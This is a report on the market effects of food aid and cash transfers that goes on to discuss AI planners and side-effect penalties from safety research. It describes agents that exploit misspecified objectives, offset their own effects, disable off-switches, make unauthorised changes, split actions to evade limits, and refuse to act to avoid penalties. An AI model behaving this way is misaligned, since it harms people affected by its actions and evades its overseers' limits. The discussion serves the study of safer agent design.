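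In the earlier example of an isolated market, giving away 1,000 tonnes of imported maize in a market of 10,000 tonnes lowers the price by 8.75%. Suppose the agency instead buys the maize in a second isolated market of the same size and trucks it in. The price still falls by 8.75% in the first market, but it rises by 12.5% in the second, where net buyers pay more for food and receive no aid. If the agency buys and distributes the maize in the same market, the two effects mostly cancel out, and the price rises by 3.75%, as it would with cash.

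### Speed and cost

The clearest advantage of local buying is speed. In a 2009 audit, GAO examined deliveries to ten African countries between 2004 and 2008. Food that donors shipped from abroad took an average of 147 days to get from purchase order to the World Food Programme in the recipient country. Food that the Programme bought locally took 35 days, and food it bought elsewhere in the region took 41. Food that the Programme bought outside the region with donated cash took 91 days. Half of the 112 days that local buying saved therefore came from donating cash instead of food.

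Lentz, Passarelli and Barrett (2013), in *The Timeliness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Local and Regional Procurement*, found a similar gain. They compared American-funded local purchases, cash and vouchers in nine countries with American food shipments to the same countries over the same period. The local purchases, cash and vouchers arrived nearly 14 weeks sooner, cutting delivery time by 62%. Faster delivery can also help farmers, since late food may compete with the next harvest.

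The savings in money were less consistent. Lentz and colleagues found that buying grain locally cost less than half as much on average, but that local processed foods were not always cheaper. GAO found no saving in Latin America. It reported that local food cost 34% less in sub-Saharan Africa, but it labeled its chart as showing that American food cost 34% more, which would make local food only about 25% cheaper.

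Local suppliers can also fail to deliver. The charity World Vision waited more than five extra months for one purchase in Mozambique because it had wrong information about the supplier's stocks, and many of the bags it received were underweight. *Tradeoffs or Synergies?* (Harou, Upton and colleagues, 2013) compared local buying with American shipments in Burkina Faso and Guatemala. Local buying usually did at least as well on cost, speed, quality and effects on prices, but neither method was better on every measure in either country.

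### Prices where agencies buy

Most local purchases seem to have been too small to affect prices much. Garg, Barrett and colleagues (2013), in *Market Prices and Food Aid Local and Regional Procurement and Distribution*, studied several foods in seven countries and in most cases found no statistically significant link between local buying and the level or volatility of prices. According to GAO, an outside evaluation of 20 USDA-funded pilot projects concluded that they had "negligible and fleeting impacts, if any, in procurement markets".

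In Ethiopia in 2006, however, long-running purchases after a good harvest contributed to a jump in prices. And in 2007 the World Food Programme bought maize in Malawi because official figures showed a surplus, but a few months later the country was short of food. The people in charge had also misjudged Malawi's food supply five years earlier, when the country ended up with too much.

Tschirley, Myers and Zavale (2014), in *MSU/FSG Study of the Impact of WFP Local and Regional Food Aid*, chose to study markets where effects were likely to be largest. The World Food Programme, which paid for the study, had bought an unusually large share of the maize that farmers sold in Uganda and Mozambique, and large amounts of beans in Ethiopia. The researchers estimated the effect of these purchases on prices from 2001 to 2011 in two ways. The first used a model of supply and demand that assumed well-connected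 markets. The second used past links between purchases and prices to estimate what prices would have been without the purchases.

| | Average share of marketed crop bought | Price rise in the model | Price rise estimated from past prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, Uganda | 14% | 11% | 13–16% |
| Maize, Mozambique | 7% | 5.5% | 2–7% |
| Beans, Ethiopia | 3% | 3% | 4–5% |

The earlier price formula gives almost the same answer for Uganda. The model assumes that when the price rises by 1%, farmers sell 0.7% more and consumers buy 0.8% less. Consumers buy only 71% of the marketed maize, so their cut equals about 0.57% of the market, and exports add another 0.04%. Dividing the agency's 14% share by the sum of these responses, 1.31, gives a price rise of about 11%. In the year when the agency bought the most, its share reached 25%, and the model estimates a price rise of about 20%.

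The estimates from past prices are less certain than their agreement with the model suggests, because the agency chose when to buy. The method would understate the effect of its purchases if it bought more when maize was plentiful and cheap, and overstate the effect if it bought more when a regional drought was already raising prices.

### Who paid for Ugandan maize

Tschirley and colleagues then used household surveys to work out who had gained and who had lost. About 44% of Ugandan households were net buyers of maize, 32% were net sellers, and the rest neither bought nor sold any. The average loss was 0.12% of income, and about three-quarters of households gained or lost less than 1%.

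Some poor families lost far more than the average. Among the poorest third of households, over 13% lost more than 3% of their income, and nearly 6% lost more than 5%. Only 4.4% gained more than 3%. An 11% rise in the price of maize costs a family 3% of its income only if the family spends at least a quarter of its budget on maize and sells hardly any. Such families also have the most to gain when imported food aid makes grain cheaper, as Levinsohn and McMillan found for wheat in Ethiopia.

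These estimates leave out some benefits. Ugandan traders told the researchers that selling to the World Food Programme had led them to invest in equipment for cleaning and drying grain, although poor-quality maize became a serious problem again in late 2012. In Malawi and Ethiopia, makers of fortified foods praised the agency's training. But its orders drew so many Ethiopian companies into the business that together they could produce about 300,000 tonnes a year, far more than aid agencies were ever likely to buy.

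Tschirley and colleagues recommend buying more processed food, partly because it would largely spare poor families a rise in the price of maize. But Lentz and colleagues found that buying processed food locally did not always save money, so an agency that judged its purchases only by cost per tonne would keep buying maize.

### Cash in remote Philippine villages

Cash can harm people outside a programme in much the same way. In 2008 the Philippine government began testing Pantawid, which pays poor families to keep their children in school and use health services for mothers and young children. The payments equalled nearly a quarter of a family's income. The evaluation covered 130 villages, half with the programme and half without, according to IPA's *Evaluating the 10-year Impacts of Conditional Cash Transfers*.

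Because the trial was randomised, researchers could compare children whose families earned too much to qualify with similar children in villages without the programme. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, found that the programme raised stunting among the ineligible children by 11 percentage points, or 34%, which implies a rise from about 32% to about 43%. Stunted children are very short for their age, usually because they have been badly nourished for a long time. The effect was still there two and a half years after the programme began.

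Severe stunting fell by 40% among children in families that received the cash, according to the World Bank's *In Fighting Poverty, Cash Transfer Programs Should Be Wary of Negative Spillovers* (2019). An official who tracked only these families would have seen a clear success and missed that the same outcome was getting worse among their neighbors. Those neighbors were hardly rich, since the program's income limit was equivalent to about $2.15 a person a day.

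The researchers think this happened because the cash raised the price of fresh, protein-rich food. Egg prices rose by 5–8% on average, and by as much as 25% where a large share of households qualified. The price of rice did not change, because traders can carry rice to a remote village without it spoiling. In an earlier version of the paper, Filmer and colleagues estimate that the payments raised total income by 15% in a village with typical coverage.

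The evidence that the programme harmed these children is stronger than the evidence that prices were the reason. Officials randomised the cash but not the price of eggs, and a price rise of 5–8% seems small for such a large increase in stunting. But the effects on both prices and stunting were larger where villages were more remote and received more cash, as we would expect if higher prices caused the harm. National spending surveys showed the same pattern in prices as the programme expanded.

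The problem is probably uncommon. Eeshani Kandpal, one of the researchers, said that only about 4% of Philippine households live where these conditions hold. Cash also had little or no effect on prices in the Mexican and Ethiopian studies. But those results were for mostly packaged foods and grain, which, like rice, keep and travel well, so they do not rule out a rise in the price of eggs or milk.

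Filmer and colleagues suggest paying every household in selected areas, which they think would avoid the harm at a moderate extra cost. Prices might still rise, since the village would receive even more cash, but everyone facing them would have some of the money. Kandpal also suggested better roads and supply chains, or giving food instead of cash in the most remote places. She urged governments to monitor the prices of perishable foods in particular. A planner that watched only staple grains would have missed the problem.

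### Choosing between food, cash and vouchers

Aid agencies therefore need to choose a form of aid for each place. *Market Information and Food Insecurity Response Analysis*, a 2009 paper by Christopher Barrett and three colleagues, gives a method for doing so, which consists of two main questions.

The agency first checks whether local markets work well enough for cash. Staff find out whether hungry households can reach a market, whether traders compete, and whether traders would bring in more food at about the current price if people had more to spend. If so, the agency gives cash or vouchers. If not, it checks whether it can buy enough food nearby without pushing up prices too much. If it can, it buys there, and otherwise it ships food from further away.

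| Form of aid | Likely effect on prices | Who may lose | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or vouchers | A rise where recipients shop | Other people who buy the same foods | Traders compete and can restock easily |
| Food bought nearby | A rise where the agency buys, often a fall where it distributes | Net buyers in the first place, farmers and traders in the second | A nearby surplus is large compared with the purchase |
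| Food from overseas | Usually a fall where the agency distributes | Local farmers and traders | Markets work badly and there is no surplus nearby |

The first question is mostly about em, the price formula's term for the response of trade. In a remote Philippine village, em is high for rice and low for eggs, so the answer can differ from food to food. Vouchers let an agency steer spending towards particular foods. But if a voucher covers less than a family already spends on those foods, the family can use it in place of its own money, and the voucher then works much like cash.

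Food is the better choice when traders cannot bring in more of it, such as when fighting has closed the roads or the whole region has had a bad harvest. Cash would then mainly push up the price of whatever food was left. Food can also be better where a single shop would raise its prices and take much of the value of a cash payment, or where malnourished children need special products that no local company makes.

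The method works only if the answers are correct, and Malawi in 2007 shows how easily an agency can think there is a surplus when there is none. The World Food Programme tried to guard against such mistakes by comparing local and world prices, so that it could buy elsewhere when local food became more expensive than food from abroad. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on a harvest forecast, but it takes effect only after the local price has risen.

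The method also assumes that an agency is free to act on the answers, but American agencies were not free to do so for most of the history of food aid.

### Why change came slowly

According to Lentz, Barrett and Gómez (2012), in *The Impacts of Local and Regional Procurement of US Food Aid*, the World Food Programme began buying food locally in Asia in the 1970s and in Africa in the 1980s, but most agencies bought only small amounts this way until about the 2000s. By 2009, most other donor governments had switched from giving food to giving agencies cash to buy it.

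The United States moved later and more cautiously. In 2008 Congress authorised a pilot programme for local buying of $60 million over five years. This was $12 million a year, less than half a percent of the $2.8 billion it provided for food aid in 2008, although it soon added $125 million for uses that included local buying. There were reasonable grounds for caution, as GAO found that nobody had systematically collected evidence on the quality of locally bought food, and that agencies often lacked the market information to know how much they could safely buy.

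But the law was also an obstacle, because it generally required American-grown food and reserved up to 75% of the cargo for American-flagged ships. This gave farmers, millers and shipping companies a stake in the programme. The shipping rule alone cost Food for Peace an average of $47.5 million a year between 2012 and 2018, according to an American Enterprise Institute study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Congress cut the shipping requirement by 25 percentage points in 2012.

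USAID avoided the purchasing rules by paying for the Emergency Food Security Program with disaster relief money, which it did not have to spend on American food. Food for Peace kept most of its old rules, though, so officials who wanted to return to buying American food did not need a new law.

### The 2015 trade decision

Trade negotiators had their own reasons to restrict food aid, which governments could use to get around limits on export subsidies. When a government guarantees its farmers a high price, they grow more than people at home will buy. If the guaranteed price is $300 a tonne and the world price is $200, the government can buy 1,000 surplus tonnes and sell them abroad at a loss of $100,000. If trade rules forbid this subsidy, it can give the grain away as food aid instead. This costs $300,000 before shipping but removes the same surplus from the home market.

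In Nairobi in December 2015, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to end export subsidies for farm products and adopted rules for food aid. Kerr (2016) explains in *The WTO and Food Aid* that the European Union would give up export subsidies only if other countries could not use food aid as a substitute. The WTO's *Export Competition* (2015) allows monetization, the sale of donated food, only to pay for transporting and delivering aid, or to address food shortages that cause chronic hunger in the least-developed countries and in developing countries that import more food than they export. Donors must also have the market analysed before each sale.

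The second exception is broad because many countries that receive food aid qualify, so American agencies could keep selling food in them.

The rules on giving food away are looser still. Members must not send food where they could have "reasonably foreseen" that it would harm local or regional production. The wording is stricter than that of the Bellmon amendment, which covers only substantial harm, but Kerr points out that a government that sent a shipment would presumably consider its own expectations reasonable. The decision also names no one to judge whether an emergency exists. Kerr concludes that the decision protects emergency aid but leaves governments free to use food aid to dispose of surpluses. A ban on giving food would have closed this gap, but WTO decisions require every member to agree, and some would not agree to a ban.

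### American food only

The American-only rules for Food for Peace in 2026 partly reversed the move towards cash and local buying. USDA said its new approach was meant to give taxpayers and farmers a return, let officials trace every dollar, and make countries less dependent on aid. It did not argue that local purchases had cost more or done more damage to markets.

Supporters also have practical arguments. USDA ran the original programme and already managed two other food aid programmes. American mills can reliably make fortified foods to a known standard, which some local suppliers have struggled to do. Clayton reported in *Ag Groups Press Case on Food for Peace* that the North American Millers' Association led more than 80 groups in lobbying for the transfer. The head of the National Association of Wheat Growers said that wheat aid feeds hungry people while increasing demand for American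 crops. Farm groups' support may also help the programme survive. Even Vigersky, a critic of the new rules, writes that the choice has always been between an imperfect programme and none.

The benefit to farmers as a whole is small. USDA's first agreement with the World Food Programme included 31,000 tonnes of wheat, less than a tenth of one percent of an American harvest of around 50 million tonnes. A mill with a large food aid contract has much more at stake than a typical farmer, which may explain why the millers led the campaign.

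Critics say the rules make the aid less useful. Dina Esposito, a former USAID official, wrote that USDA and farm lobbyists "regularly pushed for commodities regardless of local needs", and warned that USDA might neglect therapeutic foods for malnourished children. The first agreement partly addresses this concern, because it included 22,000 tonnes of specialised nutritious food and promised more. But about three-quarters of the tonnage Clayton lists was rice, cornmeal, sorghum and wheat.

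Another rule could hurt the farmers it is meant to help. Vigersky reports that aid organisations must spend half of their grant money on American food and freight. In a place like eastern Congo, where trucks and guards are expensive, the other half may not cover delivery. An organisation could meet the rule with less food to deliver by buying food that costs more per tonne. It would then buy fewer tonnes from American farmers, and people might get a worse mix of foods.

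### When the objective rewards the harm

Better forecasts would not have settled this argument, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI planner can ship 1,000 tonnes of American grain or buy 1,340 tonnes locally for the same money, in line with GAO's chart. It scores one point for each tonne delivered and an extra *w* points for each tonne bought from American farmers. Shipping earns 1,000 × (1 + *w*) points and local buying earns 1,340, so the planner ships whenever *w* is above 0.34.

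Even with a perfect forecast that the shipment will cost farmers in the receiving country $300,000, the planner would make the same choice, because its score doesn't include those losses. If its owners also reward it for winning new customers for American grain, the forecast could make matters worse. A country whose farmers grow less has to import more, so the planner could use the forecast to find the places where a shipment would displace the most local grain.

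The calculation leaves out a lot, and American officials have never worked from a formula like this. But their rules rewarded sales of American crops as well as the relief of hunger, and a planner with the same mixed objective would have the same reason to overlook, or even seek, losses among foreign farmers. Forecasts would still be useful to people who could change the objective. Evidence on cost and speed helped make the case for local buying after 2009. The same evidence was available in 2026, but the officials in charge gave more weight to selling American crops.

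## Penalising an AI planner for its impact

A planner that scores points only for tonnes of food delivered loses none for hurting farmers. Its designers could subtract points for farmers' losses, but only if they had thought of farmers, and harms like the rise in Philippine egg prices are easy to miss. Impact regularization subtracts points for any change the planner makes to the world, in an attempt to cover the harms nobody listed.

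*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. A penalty on change in general would also cover the damage they hadn't listed. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of things may already reflect what people want, and accidents disrupt it.

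This argument is weaker for food aid, because nobody arranged a famine to suit themselves.

### The formula and the baseline

Most versions of the penalty fit a form given by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

score = task reward − λ × distance between the resulting state and the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world that the designers compare the planner's results with. The number λ (lambda) sets how many points the planner loses for each unit of distance from the baseline. The planner ignores its impact if λ is zero and does nothing if λ is very large.

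The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the designers switched the agent on. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so agents with this baseline tended to take it off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

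The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to what the researchers call offsetting, where the agent undoes an effect of its own actions to return to the baseline. In another simulation, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as impact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

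Stepwise inaction compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent can leave it alone. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the agent has to simulate several steps ahead, with and without its action, to notice the damage. A planner shipping grain would have to simulate at least as far ahead as the next harvest.

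Levinsohn and McMillan's simulation of Ethiopia without food aid resembles the inaction baseline, while Arega and Shively's study of individual deliveries is closer to stepwise inaction. Even with perfect data, the two methods could give very different results, so a planner could receive a large penalty or almost none for the same shipments, depending on which baseline its designers chose.

### Measuring the distance

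An obvious way to measure distance is to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can't get back, and neither can an agent that has broken a hundred, so both would pay the same. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

distance = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all possible states of the world, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. The distance is the average loss of reachability across all states, with any gain counted as zero.

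Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to a goal required the agent to push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck. A slightly longer path left the box movable. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path, while agents with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner. When the researchers combined relative reachability with stepwise inaction, agents also left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

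Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

score = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from goal i if it took action a in state s. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing) terms, so that the result doesn't depend on the units. This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and its designers would want to penalise that.

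Turner and colleagues chose 30 other goals at random and tested agents in five grid worlds, where the agents had to avoid harms such as bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. An agent with the full method achieved the best outcome in all five, compared with three for relative reachability with the inaction baseline and two for an agent with no penalty. But the full-method agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version without such a model failed the off-switch test. When λ was above 1, agents never reached the goal, because reaching it earned 1 point and incurred a penalty of λ.

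The choice of measure would matter greatly for food aid. A measure that counts only irreversible changes would include childhood stunting and permanently abandoned farms, but it would ignore a bad season for farmers, because prices can recover. Neither method is ready to use on a real market. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond grid worlds because it compares every pair of states.

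### Tests on language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually has no table of states to compare. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to such agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models. In the paper's test on text adventure games, a stronger model rated each available action for usefulness, and five weaker models rated it on concerns such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between the weaker models' ratings of that action and their ratings of a cautious baseline action.

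Overman and Bayati also let λ adjust itself:

new λ = λ + η × (observed harm − tolerated harm)

With a step size η of 0.1 and a tolerated rate of 10%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The table gives results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. Violations are avoidable ethical breaches such as stealing or lying.

| Setting | Rate of violations | Reward in the game |
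|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Tolerated rate of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Tolerated rate of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Tolerated rate of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest setting cut violations by about 40% without reducing reward. The strictest setting reduced reward by more than a quarter, although results varied a lot between runs.

This is a promising way to set λ, but it assumes that the baseline action does no harm and that the planner soon learns what harm it did. Both assumptions are hard to meet in food aid. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average rate of harm, and show that a delay of D steps can raise that limit by D divided by the number of steps so far. Suppose a planner decides on shipments every month and waits a year for harvest figures. After five years, the delay alone adds 12/60, or 20 percentage points, to the rate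 of harm that the proof allows. The planner might do much better than that, but the proof would not guarantee it.

Designers can also apply penalties during training. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to carry out computer tasks and penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per task. The model succeeded at only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the test is weak evidence of how much a penalty would reduce a capable agent's success rate. In a separate test, they removed the reward for finishing the task and kept only the penalty. The agents' success rate fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid mistakes is to do nothing.

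A penalty also doesn't teach an agent what to do instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that training small models to avoid bad actions gave no benefit beyond training them on good examples. Li and Shi's results are compatible with this, because their full method also rewarded agents for following the rules and showed them how to do so.

The experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) resembles food aid more closely, because the harm falls on uninvolved people. One AI agent asks another for a favour, and granting it carelessly can break something that an absent team relies on. A side-effect penalty cut the share of granted favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. If both rates cover the same requests, harmful favours fell from about 34 to 17 per 100 requests, and harmless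 ones rose from about 43 to 54. Most of the improvement would then have come from agents finding safer ways to help.

These penalties deal with damage traceable to a particular action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how common such damage is without a penalty, testing 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the records were linked to others, such as meetings in a recurring series.

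Authorisation would be a poor test for a food aid planner, because one with permission to ship grain could lower every farmer's income in a district without taking any unauthorised action. None of these experiments included a market, so they provide no direct evidence about harm that spreads through prices.

### A penalty on price changes

The two example markets from earlier in the report show what such a penalty might do. A shipment of 1,000 tonnes lowers the price by 8.75% in the isolated market and by about 1.2% in the connected one. Suppose a planner earns one point for each tonne it ships and loses 200 points for each percentage point it changes the price.

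| | Isolated market | Connected market |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty | 1,750 | about 240 |
| Score | −750 | about 760 |
| Decision | Send nothing | Send everything |

This is sensible in an ordinary year. The planner avoids the market where it would do the most damage, without its designers having to mention farmers. The result is also fairly robust, since any λ from about 115 to 825 points leads to the same decision.

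Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values of λ may be very small. Designers who start with a high λ and lower it step by step could go straight from a planner that does nothing to one that does harm.

Part of the problem is that the planner's choice is all or nothing. Each tonne sent to the isolated market earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 1.75, so if the first tonne isn't worth sending, no tonne is. A penalty on the square of the price change would allow a compromise. If the penalty were 20 points times the square of the price change, measured in percent, the planner would send about 330 tonnes to the isolated market, lowering the price there by just under 3%, and still send the full amount to the connected one.

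### When the price has already spiked

Suppose the harvest in the isolated market fails and the price doubles from $200 to $400 a tonne. For simplicity, assume the shipment still lowers the price by 8.75%, to $365. The original penalty of 200 points per percentage point then gives opposite results depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline price | Score for sending nothing | Score for sending 1,000 tonnes | Decision |
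|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction or stepwise inaction | $400 | 0 | −750 | Send nothing |
| Starting state, planner switched on before the harvest failed | $200 | −20,000 | −15,500 | Send everything |
| Starting state, planner switched on during the famine | $400 | 0 | −750 | Send nothing |

With a baseline of $400, the planner leaves people to go hungry to keep the price at its famine level, but it gets credit for bringing the price back towards normal if the baseline is $200.

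The figures simplify a real famine. Hungry families would eat more of the ration, which would make the price fall less, but the failed harvest would shrink the market, which would make the price fall more. With a baseline of $400, the planner would send the food if it expected the price to fall by less than 5%. But it would still count relief as damage, and it would be least likely to send food where the food would lower prices most.

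Using the earlier price as the baseline can also cause harm. If a good harvest lowered the price to $150, the planner could earn points by buying up grain until the price returned to $200. Poor families who buy their food would then lose the benefit of the harvest, much as the customer lost the sushi.

Designers could avoid both mistakes by penalising only falls below a normal price for the time of year. The planner would then receive no penalty for the fall from $400 to $365, and the full 1,750-point penalty for a fall from $200 to $182.50. This is probably the best simple rule for grain, but someone has to estimate the normal price, which GAO found difficult in its 2017 audit.

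### Gains and losses for different people

A penalty on price changes also treats buyers' gains as damage. Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant that is penalised for each kilogram of waste. An AI system running the plant would choose a process that produces toxic waste over one that produces a slightly larger amount of harmless waste. Amodei and colleagues had already recognised this problem. They described side effects as a stand-in for harm to others and wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

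One reply is to measure value instead of change. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026) count an agent as harmful only if it leaves people worse off, by their own preferences, than if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, food that relieves a famine is a benefit however much it changes prices. But a single measure of value can hide some people's losses. Levinsohn and McMillan estimate that cheaper wheat benefited Ethiopian consumers by $159 million and cost farmers $125 million. The total rose, so the farmers' loss would trigger no penalty.

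Another reply is to penalise losses to other people separately. *Be Considerate* (2021), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, proposes making an agent's reward depend partly on how its actions affect what others can expect to achieve. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) had argued that considering others' interests could complement a general impact penalty.

The outcome then depends on how the planner weighs losses against gains. In the Ethiopian example, the price change fails the test if each dollar lost counts for more than about $1.27 gained. If the planner also counts the free wheat, worth roughly $128 million at the market price, the threshold rises to about $2.30. Designers would have to defend the weight they chose, but the choice would at least be visible. A planner with such a penalty would also have a reason to compensate farmers.

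The planner still has to identify who loses, and a penalty based on rice prices would not have counted the harm to Philippine children. Penalising losses to others brings back some of the problem a general penalty was supposed to solve, because somebody has to decide whose losses to measure and how.

### When doing nothing does harm

Under either inaction baseline, a planner incurs no penalty for doing nothing, even if people die as a result. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Similarly, under stepwise inaction, a planner already feeding a district could stop all deliveries without penalty, although an abrupt withdrawal can hurt people who had counted on them.

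Designers could respond by increasing the task reward. In the famine example, a reward of more than 1.75 points a tonne would make the planner send the food. This is a reasonable response because tonnes delivered are a crude measure of what food is worth to starving people. But it works only if the designers can say in advance how much more a tonne is worth in a famine, and the penalty was meant to protect people when designers get the reward wrong.

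Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy known to be safe, even if it isn't the best one. For food aid, that might be last year's deliveries or the agency's existing plan. A planner would then be penalised for abandoning a district, but also for correcting an old mistake. USDA's January 2026 list of countries left out Sudan, so if that list were the baseline, feeding people in Sudan would count as impact.

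### Cancelling the effects of aid

A planner delivering grain could also cancel out its own effects, like the agent that put the vase back on the belt. Suppose a planner with the inaction baseline delivers 1,000 tonnes to the isolated market. Recipients eat 300 tonnes on top of their usual meals, and the other 700 push down the price. The planner could then buy 700 tonnes from local sellers and lock them in a warehouse. The price would return to its original level, and the planner would keep its 1,000 points and incur no penalty.

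In an ordinary year, this might be a good plan, because recipients would still have their food and farmers wouldn't face a fall in prices. In a famine it would be terrible, because the aid was partly meant to lower prices. Lindner and colleagues draw the same distinction between undoing an accidental effect, which is good, and undoing the purpose of the task, which is not. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and it should close the door on its way out if wind could blow in and knock over a vase.

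Stepwise inaction prevents both. Once the grain has arrived, doing nothing means leaving the price at its new, lower level. Buying back the 700 tonnes would raise the price by about 9.6% and earn the planner a penalty of about 1,900 points. A planner that had helped to oversupply Malawi in 2003 would have been penalised for correcting the oversupply.

It would help to base the planner's reward on how well people across the district were eating instead of on tonnes delivered, because the planner would then lose reward if it locked up grain in a famine. Lindner and colleagues suggest a more general solution: map the causes and effects in the agent's world and forbid the agent to undo whatever follows from achieving its goal. They acknowledge that this is harder for tasks with no clear finishing point, and feeding a district is one of them.

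### Many planners in one market

An impact limit that works for one planner can fail when ten planners act in the same market. Suppose ten agencies each have a planner that may change the price in the isolated market by no more than 1%. Each planner sends 100 tonnes, which lowers the price by about 0.9% and so stays within the limit. Together, the ten shipments lower the price by 8.75%. USDA and USAID ran the same risk in 2009, when they separately approved wheat sales in Malawi.

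The squared penalty has the same weakness. Each planner would lose about 15 points for sending 100 tonnes and gain 100, so all ten would send their grain, while a single planner facing the same penalty would stop at about 330 tonnes. The original penalty of 200 points per percentage point avoids this problem because it deducts the same number of points per tonne for small and large shipments. Designers who soften a penalty to allow moderate actions may therefore make it easier to evade by splitting a large action into smaller ones.

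*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives an example with fifty AI purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company is willing to risk $250,000 a day. When one price alert prompts all of them to buy, separate checks let them exceed the company's limit 2.4 times over. The paper proposes a shared ledger that charges every order against one total before it goes through. The common alert makes the agents act together even if they never communicate, as Malawi's 2002 shortage did with donors, officials and traders.

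Experiments confirm that AI agents often coordinate badly over something they share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one test, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

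Sending messages was not always enough, partly because agents acted before reading them. When agents arranged group meals and trips, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the key request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, but in the computing test, a lead agent that told the others which jobs mattered most helped a great deal.

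These results support shared control, but they do not test shared limits on harm. The computing budget was fixed, so the agents could not exceed it, and large teams did badly partly because many agents never acted. Aid agencies sharing a market face the opposite danger of sending too much, since nothing physically stops them.

A shared ledger for food aid would need a sound estimate of how much each market can absorb, because an error in that estimate would mislead every planner at once. It would also need someone with the power to refuse a shipment, a power the American limits did not give anyone. It would cover only the agencies that joined. In Malawi, it would have left out the government and cross-border traders, so the planners would have had to estimate how much maize both were about to bring in.

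## Predicting side effects before acting

Limits on what a market can absorb and penalties on price changes both depend on accurate forecasts. If a planner could predict whom a shipment would hurt, it could weigh that harm directly or show the prediction to an official who could weigh it. But economists have struggled to measure these harms even with years of later data, and a planner has to estimate them before the food is shipped.

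### What the model has to contain

Many of the people at risk are not on any list of recipients. To foresee a disincentive effect, a planner needs to know roughly who buys and sells the food nearby, including how many are net sellers, how much of their income comes from the crop, and how poor the net buyers are. Without this information, it might correctly predict that maize will become 9% cheaper but fail to identify anyone who would be harmed.

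It also needs to estimate how strongly the price will respond, which depends on trade links. In the earlier example, the same delivery lowered the price by 1.2% in a connected market and 8.75% in an isolated one. A flood that washes out a bridge can isolate a connected market overnight. A planner that relied on five years of average prices could then underestimate the price drop by a factor of about seven in the month when people most needed food.

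Other donors' shipments matter because traders can't cut their deliveries by more than they were bringing in. In the earlier example, traders who brought 500 tonnes of grain a month into a town could offset one agency's 300 tonnes by delivering less. But if a second agency is already giving away 400 tonnes, then even if the traders stop delivering, 200 tonnes have no buyer at the old price. The first agency's forecast would have been right if it had been the only agency there.

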